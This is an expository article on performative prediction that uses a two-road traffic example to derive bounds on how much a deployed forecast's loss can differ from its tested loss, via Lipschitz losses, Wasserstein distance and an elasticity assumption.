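# Bounding how much a deployed predictor shifts the outcomes it predicts: Lipschitz losses, Wasserstein distance and elasticity assumptions

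## Predictions that change what they predict

A predictor is a model that forecasts an outcome from known information, such as a road's recent history or a patient's features. Developers usually test a predictor by having it forecast outcomes that have already happened. They score each forecast with a loss, a number that is larger for worse forecasts. The expected loss is the average loss over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Developers usually deploy a predictor because its expected loss on past data is low.

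That reasoning assumes that outcomes will arise as before once people use the forecasts. Weather forecasts meet this assumption well enough, since rain falls whether or not people carry umbrellas. Forecasts of traffic, prices, graduation or hospital readmission often do not, because people act on them in ways that change the outcome. Researchers call this performative prediction. Anyone who has tested such a predictor then needs to know how much its loss in use can differ from its loss in the test.

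### A forecast that moves traffic

Travel times are an everyday example. Google says Google Maps forecasts traffic by combining live conditions with historical patterns, such as a stretch of freeway usually running at 65 mph early in the morning and at 15 to 20 mph late in the afternoon. Drivers who see a forecast may change route, and if enough of them do, the travel times change too. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a crowd leaving a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. The navigation system shows a small cross-country road as faster, many drivers take it, and soon it is no longer faster.

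*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) uses a game with two identical roads, where a trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of commuters on the road. An even split therefore means 60 minutes for everyone. The rest of this example is invented. Without a published forecast, road A attracts 35% of commuters on half of all mornings and 45% on the other half, so its trips take 48 or 56 minutes. A predictor trained on these records forecasts 52 minutes for road A and 68 for road B. An app then publishes the forecasts, and 15% of all commuters switch from B to A.

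That switch is the action, written *a*: what people do in the world because of the forecast. Here *a* is the share of commuters who switch, and *a* = 0 means that nobody does anything. The passive distribution is the distribution of outcomes when nobody acts on the predictor, and the deployed distribution is the one that arises when people do. With the absolute error in minutes as the loss, road A looks like this:

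| Road A, forecast 52 minutes | Quieter mornings | Busier mornings | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive travel time (error) | 48 (4) | 56 (4) | 4 |
| Deployed travel time (error) | 60 (8) | 68 (16) | 12 |

The expected loss triples, although the predictor is the same and its test was honest. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, a theoretical paper about forecasting in markets where algorithms trade on the forecasts, calls the difference between the two losses the feedback gap. For a predictor *f*, a history *H*, an outcome *Y* and a loss ℓ, it is

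Γ(f) = E_deployed[ℓ(f(H), Y)] − E_passive[ℓ(f(H), Y)],

where E stands for the expectation under the distribution named beside it. On road A the gap is 12 − 4 = 8 minutes.

The gap can also be negative, which is not necessarily good. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, discuss models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A forecast of likely death can lead a clinical team to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient then dies as forecast. Such a model would score better in use than in its test, partly because acting on it caused deaths. The reverse happens with school early-warning systems, which Kim and Perdomo (2023) use as their example in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. A system correctly identifies a student who is likely to drop out, the school steps in, the student graduates, and the forecast looks wrong. The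 feedback gap concerns only the accuracy of forecasts, so it doesn't measure whether deployment did any good.

### Why a historical test measures only the passive loss

Suppose two towns have identical roads and identical travel records from before the app. Nobody in the first town will heed the forecasts, but 15% of commuters in the second will switch because of them. A test on the old records gives an expected loss of 4 minutes in both towns. After launch, the loss is still 4 minutes in the first town but 12 in the second. No test on the old records could have revealed this difference in advance.

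Schmitt proves a general version of this for a simple linear model, Y = μ(H) + βA + ε, where μ(H) is the outcome expected from the history alone, A is the action, β is how strongly the outcome responds to the action, and ε is noise. In passive data A is always zero, so βA vanishes and every value of β produces the same records. But the expected squared loss after deployment is a quadratic function of β, so passive data cannot determine this loss, however much is collected.

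Real records are often less clean, because people were already acting on some older forecast while the data accumulated. Learning the response from those past actions is difficult because observing an action differs from intervening to set it. Suppose that commuters used to switch to road A mainly on wet mornings, when crashes on road B were common. Road A would then show long travel times on mornings with many switchers, but rain also slows road A, so the records mix the two effects. The mornings when 15% of commuters switched would tend to be wet. Launching an app is roughly like setting the switch at 15% on any morning, wet or dry, and the deployed distribution describes outcomes under that kind of intervention.

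*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment with an intervention of this kind on real roads. Over six months in ten large US cities, Google Maps steered trips away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city on some days and used its ordinary routing on others. The two versions alternated over consecutive days, so the choice between them did not depend on traffic. The change altered under 2% of observed trips, and speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of about 2%. The experiment measured speeds and emissions rather than forecast errors, so it does not yield a feedback gap, but it does show a small action measurably changing an outcome.

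Most evaluators have to decide before they have any such experiment, and the response to a prediction can be hard to guess. Ezaki and Nishinari's group ran their two-road game with populations of 50 AI agents built on one GPT model. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch, about 96% of the agents crowded onto one road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, yet the agents rarely did. Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning stayed near an even split. Someone with only the old travel times could hardly have predicted either result or the difference between them.

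Schmitt argues that a benchmark score is evidence about performance in deployment only if there is reason to think the gap negligible, or if somebody has bounded or measured it. Measuring the gap requires intervention, which in a hospital may mean exposing patients to the harm in question. An upper limit requires less and can still be useful. If the tested loss is 4 minutes and the gap cannot exceed 12, the loss in use cannot exceed 16, and the town can decide whether 16 is tolerable without knowing which mornings would turn out slow. Any such limit depends on the size of the action, which depends partly on how many people use the forecasts. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) found, in simulations using routes recommended by four popular services, that higher adoption concentrated the recommended routes on a smaller set of roads.

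### Drift that would have happened anyway

Outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to a predictor. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of an ageing population, which changes a hospital's data regardless of which models the hospital uses. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes performative drift, which a predictive model causes, from intrinsic drift, which has other causes, and notes that both can occur in the same system at once.

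Comparing the loss before and after launch mixes the app's effect with changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose roadworks begin on road A in the week the app launches and add 10 minutes to every trip, while the forecast stays at 52. Without the app, trips would take 58 or 66 minutes and the expected loss would be 10. With it, they take 70 or 78 minutes and the expected loss is 22. The loss has risen by 18 minutes since the test, but 6 of those would have come without the app. The feedback gap is the other 12, because it compares the same morning with and without the action. It is larger than the earlier 8 because the forecast is now below every possible travel time, so each minute that the switchers add counts in full. A limit on the feedback gap therefore doesn't limit the loss that roadworks add. It can be used with the tested loss to bound the loss in deployment only if the passive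 distribution has stayed as it was during the test.

### Changed outcomes and changed people

In the road example, the same commuters set out each morning and only their travel times differ. Kim and Perdomo call this special case outcome performativity. Formally, individuals with features *x* come from a fixed distribution, a prediction or decision follows, and the probability of the outcome depends on both the features and the prediction or decision. For example, a student's early-warning score can affect whether the student graduates, but not the student's earlier test scores or background.

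The category excludes changes in who or what appears. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a system that sorts incoming patients by urgency may alter which patients arrive, while the medical relation between symptoms and conditions stays the same. The category also excludes people who change their own features to get a better result, as when a patient exaggerates symptoms at discharge because high-risk patients receive more follow-up care. Similarly, if rerouting traffic worked too well, more people would start driving and the benefit would disappear, as Alexandre Bayen, who co-wrote the Google study, told SFGATE in remarks reproduced in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026). The experimenters kept their changes marginal for that reason.

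Many monitoring systems look for changes in a model's inputs, so they can miss a change that affects only the outcomes. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) reports that what it calls target drift can lower accuracy without altering the distribution of the features.

By the second morning, the predictor's history contains a travel time that the first morning's forecast helped to produce, so the forecasts have changed the features as well as the outcomes. Schmitt therefore defines a one-step version of the loss after deployment, in which the histories come from the passive distribution and only the current action differs. The simplest bound on the feedback gap covers this one-step case.

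### From Morgenstern to performative prediction

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity, which would then influence the outcomes it predicted. He saw this as a basic difference between forecasting natural and social events.

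In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed in reply that if outcomes respond continuously to a published forecast, at least one forecast will come true after it is published. Robert Lucas raised a related difficulty about economic policy in 1976. According to strategy+business, he objected that the large econometric models of the day did not rest on relationships that would hold steady when policy changed.

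Machine learning developed largely without this discussion, and its standard theory treated the source of the data as fixed. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues proposed a framework that assigns to every model the distribution of data its deployment would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast this with the older economics, in which Morgenstern considered one central forecast about a whole economy. A modern predictor makes a separate forecast for each person, and both the outcomes and the people's features may change in response.

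Whether a forecast's influence on its target is fatal, as Morgenstern thought, depends on how strong that influence is. Two things can keep the feedback gap small. One is a loss that changes little as the outcome changes. On road A, the absolute error can grow by at most one minute for every minute added to the trip. The other is an outcome that responds weakly to the action. Each additional 1% of commuters who switch adds 0.8 minutes to a trip on road A. If 15% of commuters switch, these two rates limit the gap to 12 minutes, and the actual gap was 8 minutes.

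## From a shift in outcomes to a change in expected loss

The 12-minute limit for road A was easy to find because every trip became longer by the same amount. In most real shifts, some outcomes move a lot, some a little, and some in the opposite direction. Extending the argument to these shifts requires a single measure of how far the whole distribution has moved, and the Wasserstein distance, W1, provides it. Given this distance, a limit on the change in expected loss depends only on the loss function. The elasticity constant κ is a separate assumption about how far an action can move outcomes.

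### How far a distribution has moved

Picture a distribution as a pile of earth, with more earth where outcomes are more likely. W1 is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work means the amount of earth times the distance it travels. A plan for moving the earth is a coupling. Formally, a coupling is a joint distribution of two outcomes, Y and Y′, in which Y taken alone follows the passive distribution P and Y′ taken alone follows the deployed distribution Q. For outcomes on a line,

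W1(P, Q) = the smallest value of E|Y − Y′| over all couplings of P and Q.

Suppose only 5% of commuters switch to road A, which adds 4 minutes to each trip. Travel times that were 48 or 56 minutes, equally often, become 52 or 60. One plan moves 48 to 52 and 56 to 60, an average distance of 4 minutes. Another moves 48 to 60 and 56 to 52, an average of 8. Every other plan mixes these two, so the smallest average distance, W1, is 4 minutes.

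A coupling doesn't have to pair outcomes from the same morning, but it can. One valid coupling pairs each morning's outcome without the app with that morning's outcome with the app. W1 is the smallest average distance over all couplings, so it never exceeds the average distance the outcomes actually moved.

In one dimension there is no need to search through plans. Let F_P(t) be the probability that a passive outcome is at most t, and F_Q(t) the same for a deployed outcome. These are the cumulative distribution functions, and W1 is the area between their graphs:

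W1(P, Q) = ∫ |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)| dt.

To see why, take any point t on the line. The two distributions put different amounts of probability to the left of t, and the difference, |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)|, has to cross t under any plan. Adding up the crossings over all t gives the total work, so no plan can do better than the area. A plan that matches outcomes in order, lowest with lowest and highest with highest, never sends probability across the same point in both directions, so it achieves the area exactly. De Angelis and Gray (2021), in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs*, give the full proof. For the 4-minute shift the calculation is short:

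| Travel time t (minutes) | F_P | F_Q | Difference × width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 to 52 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| 52 to 56 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 56 to 60 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Total | | | W1 = 4 |

The same sum of rectangles works for any two sets of recorded outcomes, as *Multi-Dimensional Wasserstein Distance Implementation in Scipy* (2025) explains.

Here W1 equals the change in the average travel time, from 52 to 56 minutes. De Angelis and Gray show that this happens whenever the whole distribution shifts in one direction. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) proves that W1 is always at least the change in the mean, and it can be much larger. If travel times of 48 and 56 minutes became 44 and 60, the mean would stay at 52, but W1 would be 4 and the average error of a 52-minute forecast would rise from 4 minutes to 8.

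### Why L times the distance is enough

A loss is Lipschitz in the outcome with constant L if moving the outcome by some distance never changes the loss by more than L times that distance. Fix one history and the forecast ŷ that the predictor makes from it, and take any coupling of P and Q. Then

E_Q[ℓ(ŷ, Y′)] − E_P[ℓ(ŷ, Y)] = E[ℓ(ŷ, Y′) − ℓ(ŷ, Y)]

≤ E|ℓ(ŷ, Y′) − ℓ(ŷ, Y)|

≤ L · E|Y′ − Y|.

The first line holds because the marginals of a coupling are P and Q, and the last line follows from the Lipschitz condition. Since the result holds for every coupling, it holds for the one that minimizes E|Y′ − Y|, and that minimum is W1(P, Q). Swapping P and Q gives the same bound in the other direction, so the expected loss cannot rise or fall by more than L × W1(P, Q).

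This argument also applies outside deployment. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the same inequality for a decision-maker who has estimated a distribution from a limited sample. If the estimate is within W1 distance ε of the true distribution, the expected loss computed from it is off by at most L × ε.

An evaluator has to bound W1 separately for each history and then average the bounds, as Schmitt does, because pooling histories can hide changes in outcomes. Suppose trips take 40 minutes on Mondays and 60 on Tuesdays, and a predictor forecasts both correctly. Drivers act on the forecasts, and now trips take 60 minutes on Mondays and 40 on Tuesdays. The distribution of travel times pooled over both days hasn't changed, so the W1 distance between the old and new pooled distributions is zero, yet every forecast is wrong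 by 20 minutes. Pooling cannot make the distance larger than the average of the distances for each history. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) proves one version of this, in which the distance from a distribution to a mixture is at most the average distance to the mixture's parts.

### The full theorem, and how loose the bound can be

The three lines above are the easy half of Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. The full theorem is an equality:

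W1(P, Q) = the largest value of E_Q[φ(Y)] − E_P[φ(Y)] over all functions φ with Lipschitz constant 1.

The theorem holds whenever both distributions have a finite first moment, meaning that the average size of the outcome, E|Y|, is finite. Travel times meet this condition, but some models of catastrophic damage make extreme values so likely that the average is infinite. The expected absolute error is then infinite before anyone acts, so there is nothing useful to bound. Kantorovich and Rubinstein first proved the theorem for distributions on a bounded region, according to Kuhn and colleagues, and later work removed that restriction. The Wasserstein distance is named after Leonid Vasershtein, with a different spelling, but many others also discovered it. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, quotes Ludger Rüschendorf's suggestion that "Gini–Dall'Aglio–Kantorovich–Vasersthein–Mallows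 metric" might be more accurate.

The harder half of the theorem requires a function φ whose expected value changes by exactly W1 between P and Q. On a line, one can build φ directly by making it rise with slope 1 wherever F_P is above F_Q, where probability has to move right, and fall with slope 1 wherever F_P is below F_Q, where probability has to move left. Each unit of distance that probability moves then raises φ by one unit, so the total increase in its expected value is the area between the two curves, which equals W1.

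So no smaller bound can hold for all L-Lipschitz losses. In *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems*, Shekhar and Howard (2026) draw the same conclusion in a related setting. They compare how strongly users are exposed to a new feature during an experiment with how strongly they will be exposed after a full launch. If the analyst knows only that the response to exposure is L-Lipschitz, the largest possible bias is exactly L times W1. They add that the bias in real applications can be smaller.

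An evaluator has one particular loss and one particular forecast, though, and for these the bound can be far too large. Take the original 12-minute shift on road A, from 48 or 56 minutes to 60 or 68, and vary only the forecast while holding the shift fixed:

| Forecast for road A | Passive expected error | Deployed expected error | Feedback gap | Bound (L × W1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 minutes | 4 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
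| 52 minutes | 4 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 58 minutes | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 68 minutes | 16 | 4 | −12 | 12 |

With a forecast of 48, every added minute increases the error, so the gap equals the bound. With a forecast of 52, the quieter mornings first move 4 minutes towards the forecast and then 8 minutes away from it, so the changes in error partly cancel. With a forecast of 58, the changes cancel completely. W1 treats all movement as if it increased the error, even movement towards the forecast.

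Xu (2020), in *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*, gives a sharper bound that uses W1 between the distributions of the loss instead of the distributions of the outcome. For the forecast of 52, the errors go from 4 and 4 to 8 and 16, so this distance is 8, which equals the true gap in expected loss. The bound is hard to use because it requires the distribution of errors after deployment, and an evaluator who knew that distribution could calculate the gap directly.

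### When few outcomes change but some change a lot

The main alternative to W1 is total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) also describes it as the smallest probability, over all couplings, that Y and Y′ differ. In the earth-moving analogy, TV measures how much earth has to move but not how far.

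Total variation distance (TV) also gives a bound, with a shorter proof than the one for W1. Suppose that the loss always lies in a range of width B. Under the coupling that makes the two outcomes differ least often, they differ with probability TV. The losses are equal when the outcomes are equal and differ by at most B otherwise, so the expected loss changes by at most B × TV. The loss must be bounded, but it need not be Lipschitz or even continuous.

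An absolute error that counts for at most 1, however large it is, has both L = 1 and B = 1, so both bounds apply to it. They can differ by a factor of a thousand:

| Shift | W1 | TV | Limit from W1 | Limit from TV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All probability moves from 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Probability 0.01 moves a distance of 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 |

The first shift resembles traffic, where an app may change every trip slightly. Total variation (TV) is then close to 1, which gives no useful limit because a loss between 0 and 1 can never change by more than 1. The second resembles a hospital programme that enormously raises the costs of one patient in 100 and leaves the other 99 unaffected. If the loss has a cap, TV gives a much better limit. If it has no cap, those costs are a real part of the expected loss, so the limit should include them, as the one based on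 W1 does.

A small TV distance does not guarantee a small W1, or the reverse. Madras and Sezer (2010), in *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence*, give an example in each direction. The first compares a distribution entirely at zero with one that puts probability 1/n at the value n and the rest at zero. As n grows, the TV distance shrinks towards zero, while W1 stays at 1. The second compares the uniform distribution on [0, 1] with one that ripples around it n times, with density 1 + sin(2πnx). TV is about 0.32 for every n, but W1 is 1/(2πn), or about 0.0016 for a hundred ripples, because each bit of probability moves only a short distance.

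When outcomes lie in a limited range, W1 is at most the width of the range times TV, since no probability can move further than that width. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) gives a lower bound on W1 for a finite set of outcomes, equal to TV times the smallest distance between two different outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0, the width and the smallest distance are both 1, so W1 and TV both equal the size of the change in the probability of "yes".

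### Absolute, squared and log loss

Absolute loss, |ŷ − y|, has L = 1 everywhere, as on road A. Squared loss is harder. Moving the outcome from y to y′ changes it by

(ŷ − y′)² − (ŷ − y)² = (y′ − y)(y + y′ − 2ŷ).

If outcomes and forecasts all lie between 0 and 1, the second factor is at most 2 in absolute value, so L = 2. On a range of width R, the constant is 2R. In the two-road game a trip takes between 20 and 100 minutes, so R = 80 and L = 160. For the 12-minute shift, the bound is 160 × 12 = 1,920 square minutes. The expected squared error for a forecast of 52 minutes actually rises from 16 to 160, an increase of 144. The bound holds, but it is about 13 times the actual increase, which makes it too loose for most uses.

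Squared loss has no finite L on an unlimited range. Moving probability 0.01 from a correct forecast to a point 1,000 away adds 10 to W1 and 10,000 to the expected squared error. Moving half as much probability twice as far still adds 10 to W1 but adds 20,000 to the error, and repeating this step increases the error without limit. Schmitt's paper states the W1 bound for Lipschitz losses but uses squared loss in its main theorems. One of those theorems has normally distributed outcomes, which have no upper or lower limit, so the W1 bound doesn't apply to it. The gap there is still finite, and Schmitt calculates it directly. Without a finite L, the W1 bound gives no guarantee, but the predictor may still perform well.

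There are several repairs for squared loss.

The simplest way is to show that outcomes cannot leave some range. A share always lies between 0 and 1, and a count of days in hospital within a month cannot exceed 31. The limit has to hold after deployment, so the longest trip in the old records cannot serve as one, because the app may cause longer trips. L grows with the range, so choosing a wider range to be safe weakens the bound.

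One can instead clip the loss, counting every squared error above some cap C as C. The clipped loss has L = 2√C, whatever the range of outcomes. If the cap is 900 square minutes, the loss stops growing once the error reaches 30 minutes, and L is 60. An error of 31 minutes then counts the same as one of three hours, so clipping is a poor choice when people worry most about rare, huge errors.

A third approach keeps squared loss but replaces W1 with W2, which averages squared distances and then takes the square root. The square root of the expected squared error obeys the triangle inequality, so the shift can change it by at most W2. On road A, this root error was 4 minutes before deployment and W2 is 12, so it can be at most 16 afterward, and it is actually about 12.6. This approach needs a stronger assumption about the shift, because W2 is never smaller than W1 and can be far larger. For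 example, if probability 0.01 moves a distance of 1,000 and the rest stays put, W1 is 10 and W2 is 100.

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know which of two predictors is better. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, study algorithms that keep learning while the data respond to them, and they call the plain L × W1 bound on the expected loss "far too crude" for that purpose. They bound differences instead. For two forecasts a and b of the same outcome,

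(a − y)² − (b − y)² = a² − b² − 2(a − b)y.

The y² terms cancel, leaving a straight line in y with a slope of magnitude 2|a − b|. The difference between the two losses is therefore Lipschitz even when y is unbounded, and its constant is small when the forecasts are close. A 12-minute shift can change the comparison between forecasts of 52 and 53 by at most 24 square minutes. This bound requires the shift to be the same for both forecasts. If people would respond differently to each forecast, the comparison involves two different deployed distributions, and the y² terms no longer cancel.

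Log loss is common for forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes. If the predictor gives "yes" a probability q, the loss is −ln q when the answer is yes and −ln(1 − q) when it is no. The two outcomes are one unit apart, so L is the absolute difference between the two losses, |ln(q/(1 − q))|. L is 0 at q = 0.5, about 4.6 at q = 0.99 and about 6.9 at q = 0.999, and it grows without limit as q approaches 1. The same shift in outcomes therefore changes the expected loss more when the forecast is more confident.

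For a single forecast of this kind, the bound is exact because the expected loss is linear in the true probability. Suppose an early-warning system gives a student a 99% chance of dropping out, which is correct if the school does nothing. The school offers help, and the chance falls to 89%. W1 is 0.10, the bound is 0.10 × 4.6 = 0.46, and the expected log loss rises by the same amount, from about 0.06 to 0.52. Any looseness comes from averaging over students when the loss rises for some and falls for others.

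Developers can keep L finite by restricting the predictor's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which makes L at most 4.6. Forecasting 0.99 for a certain event adds only 0.01 to the log loss, so the average loss barely rises. But the predictor then gives the same probability, 0.01, to a risk of 1 in 100 and a risk of 1 in 10,000, and that difference matters a great deal if the event is a death.

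### Losses with a cutoff

Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its Lipschitz constant is L = 1 when the outcome is yes-or-no, but no finite L works when the right answer depends on whether a continuous outcome has crossed a cutoff, because the loss jumps between 0 and 1 at the cutoff.

Suppose travel times on a road are spread evenly between 40 and 60 minutes, and a predictor outputs "no" for whether tomorrow's trip will take more than 50. If the trip time changes from 49.99 to 50.01 minutes, the loss jumps from 0 to 1. The outcome moved by 0.02 minutes, so L would have to be at least 50. No finite L is large enough for every such change, because the required L grows without limit as the move across the cutoff shrinks.

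Recording the outcome as "late" or "not late" restores L = 1, but W1 is then the change in the probability of being late, which can be large even when the change in minutes is small. The assumption about how strongly the outcome responds must therefore account for the jump that was previously in the loss.

One fix is to replace the jump with a ramp loss that is 0 up to 48 minutes, rises linearly to 1 at 50, and stays at 1 after that. Its slope is at most one half, so L = 0.5. The ramp loss is never below the zero-one loss, so any upper bound on the expected ramp loss after deployment also bounds the probability of being late. In the passive data, 50% of trips are late, taking more than 50 minutes, and another 10% fall on the ramp, where their average loss is 0.5. The expected ramp loss is therefore 0.55. If deployment moves travel times by a W1 distance of 0.1 minutes, the expected ramp loss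 can rise by at most 0.05, to 0.60, so at most 60% of trips will be late.

The choice of a two-minute ramp was not arbitrary. A narrow ramp has a large L, and a wide one counts many trips that are not late. If the passive density never exceeds M, a ramp of width w limits the rise in the probability of crossing the cutoff to

Mw/2 + W1/w,

and the best width, √(2 × W1/M), gives a limit of √(2M × W1). A ramp on the other side of the cutoff gives the same limit for a fall. In the example M is 0.05 per minute, so the best width is 2 minutes and the limit is 0.1. Gibbs and Su collect a chain of inequalities that leads to a similar limit, (1 + M) × √W1, which holds for every cutoff but is never smaller than this one and here is about 0.33.

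Because of the square root, reducing W1 by a factor of 100 reduces the limit only by a factor of 10. The limit can be reached. If deployment pushed every trip that would have taken 48 to 50 minutes to just over 50, it would move 10% of trips by an average of one minute. W1 would be only 0.1 minutes, yet an additional 10% of trips would be late. If instead every trip became 0.1 minutes longer, W1 would be the same, but only an additional 0.5% of trips would be late.

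The density must also be bounded for each history, not just for all mornings pooled. The more precisely a history determines the outcome, the larger M becomes, because outcomes cluster more tightly. If a history almost fixes the travel time at 50 minutes, the limit is useless, because a tiny shift can make nearly every such trip late.

Developers often replace zero-one loss with a smooth loss that is easier to optimise. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao mention logistic loss, a form of log loss, as a common choice. But limiting the smooth loss may do little to limit the number of wrong answers. Suppose one classifier always gives the right answer a probability of 0.501. It is always right, and its average log loss is 0.691. Another gives the right answer a probability of 0.499 in 99% of cases and nearly 1 in the rest. It is wrong 99% of the time, but its average log loss is slightly lower, at 0.688.

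Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that this reversal can also happen to worst-case losses, where an adversary may move the inputs by a limited Wasserstein distance. A classifier with almost total error in the worst case can score better on the smooth loss than one that makes no errors. They also found pairs of trained image classifiers that rank in opposite orders under classification error and cross-entropy, the general form of log loss. They show that the only losses that always preserve the ranking are positive multiples of the zero-one loss, plus an amount that depends only on the true label. The ramp doesn't always preserve rankings either, but it is never below the zero-one loss, so it still limits the number of errors.

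### When the features move too

So far the forecast has stayed the same while the outcome moved. If deployment also changes the features x from which the predictor f makes its forecast, the forecast changes as well. W1 then has to measure the movement of features and outcomes together, and the loss has to be Lipschitz in both.

For absolute loss, moving from (x, y) to (x′, y′) changes the error by at most

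|f(x′) − f(x)| + |y′ − y|.

The second term is bounded as before. The first is bounded only if the predictor is Lipschitz, meaning that its forecast changes by at most a constant K per unit of change in the features. For example, a predictor that multiplies yesterday's travel time by 0.5 and adds a fixed amount has K = 0.5. If yesterday's trip and today's are both 12 minutes longer, the error can grow by at most 6 + 12 = 18 minutes.

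Not every predictor has a finite K. A decision tree, which makes its forecast by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, might forecast 52 minutes if yesterday's trip took less than 55 minutes and 64 otherwise. If yesterday's trip goes from 54.9 to 55.1 minutes, the forecast jumps by 12 minutes. Even a well-behaved loss cannot make up for this jump. Neural networks usually do have a finite K, but it can be very large. Le and colleagues point to the extensive research on attacks that change a network's answer by making small changes to its input.

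Combining features and outcomes also requires choosing units. With the outcome alone, the choice hardly matters, because measuring time in seconds instead of minutes makes W1 sixty times larger but makes L sixty times smaller for the same loss. With several features, someone has to decide how large a difference in travel time counts as much as a one-dollar difference in income or a one-year difference in age. Any choice yields a valid bound if L and W1 both use it, but some choices yield much smaller bounds than others.

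Schmitt's one-step loss avoids these difficulties because each forecast is the same as in the test, so only the Lipschitz constant in the outcome matters. From the second morning after the app's launch, the smoothness of the predictor also matters.

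## The elasticity assumption and the bound it gives

A limit of L × W1 is only useful if someone can say how large W1 might be, and before launch nobody has seen the deployed distribution. Evaluators often know more about the action, such as how many drivers could plausibly change route or how large an order a fund may place. The elasticity assumption turns the size of the action into a limit on W1. In Schmitt's version, each history H has an elasticity constant κ(H) such that

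W1(P(Y | H, a), P(Y | H, 0)) ≤ κ(H) · ‖a‖

for every action a that could occur. P(Y | H, a) is the distribution of outcomes after history H if people take action a, and ‖a‖ is the size of the action. For a single number, such as the share of drivers who reroute, the size is just the absolute value. If the action has several parts, such as orders in several stocks, someone has to choose how to combine them into one size.

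If the loss is also L-Lipschitz in the outcome, the feedback gap satisfies Schmitt's small-feedback bound:

|Γ(f)| ≤ L · E[κ(H) · ‖π(H)‖],

where π(H) is the action that the deployed predictor leads to after history H, and the average runs over histories from the passive distribution.

### The derivation

Write R(H, a) for the expected loss of the forecast f(H) after history H if people take action a. The proof takes four lines:

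1. Γ(f) = E[R(H, π(H)) − R(H, 0)]
2. |Γ(f)| ≤ E|R(H, π(H)) − R(H, 0)|
3. |Γ(f)| ≤ L · E[W1(P(Y | H, π(H)), P(Y | H, 0))]
4. |Γ(f)| ≤ L · E[κ(H) · ‖π(H)‖]

Line 1 subtracts the two losses history by history, which is possible only because both average over the same passive histories and differ in just the current action.

Line 2 holds because the absolute value of an average is never more than the average of the absolute values. The right-hand side can be much larger than the true gap. For example, if deployment adds 3 minutes to the error on half of all mornings and removes 3 minutes on the rest, the true gap is zero but the right-hand side is 3.

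Line 3 applies the duality bound within each history. This step requires the forecast f(H) to be the same number in both terms, so the app must not revise its forecast in response to drivers switching.

Line 4 is the elasticity assumption, with κ and L measured in the same unit of distance.

The assumption also requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the action as the evaluator measures it, because the right-hand side is zero when a = 0. Suppose some commuters respond to the forecast by leaving home earlier, and none switch roads. An evaluator who counts only the people who switch roads would record a = 0 even though travel times changed. No value of κ makes the assumption hold in that case, so the evaluator has to count the early departures as part of the action.

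### A bound for travel times

Suppose each 1% of drivers rerouted shifts the distribution of travel times on a road by at most 0.3 minutes, whatever the history. The loss is the absolute error in minutes, so L = 1. If the app reroutes 5% of drivers on average, the gap between the predictor's error in its test and in its first use is at most 1 × 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 minutes. A predictor with a test error of 6 minutes will therefore have an error between 4.5 and 7.5 minutes in its first use.

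The average action was enough here because κ was the same every morning. Usually it isn't. Suppose that half of all mornings are quiet and half are busy:

| | Quiet mornings | Busy mornings | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| κ (minutes per 1% of drivers) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Drivers who reroute (%) | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Product (minutes) | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The bound uses the average of the products, 5 minutes. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.55 × 5 = 2.75 minutes, which is not a valid bound because the true gap could be as large as 5 minutes. The 2.25-minute difference is the covariance between κ and the action. If the same drivers rerouted on quiet mornings instead, both averages would stay the same, but the average product would be only 0.5 minutes.

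On real roads the covariance is probably positive. An extra car adds more delay to a road that is nearly full, and drivers have more reason to look for another route when traffic is bad. Some routing systems deliberately concentrate their action on crowded roads, as Google Research did in its ten-city experiment. The simulations in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* also suggest that the response depends on how heavy traffic is, though they measured emissions rather than forecast errors. Navigation services reduced emissions in light traffic. In heavy traffic they reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but the benefit shrank, disappeared or reversed as more drivers did.

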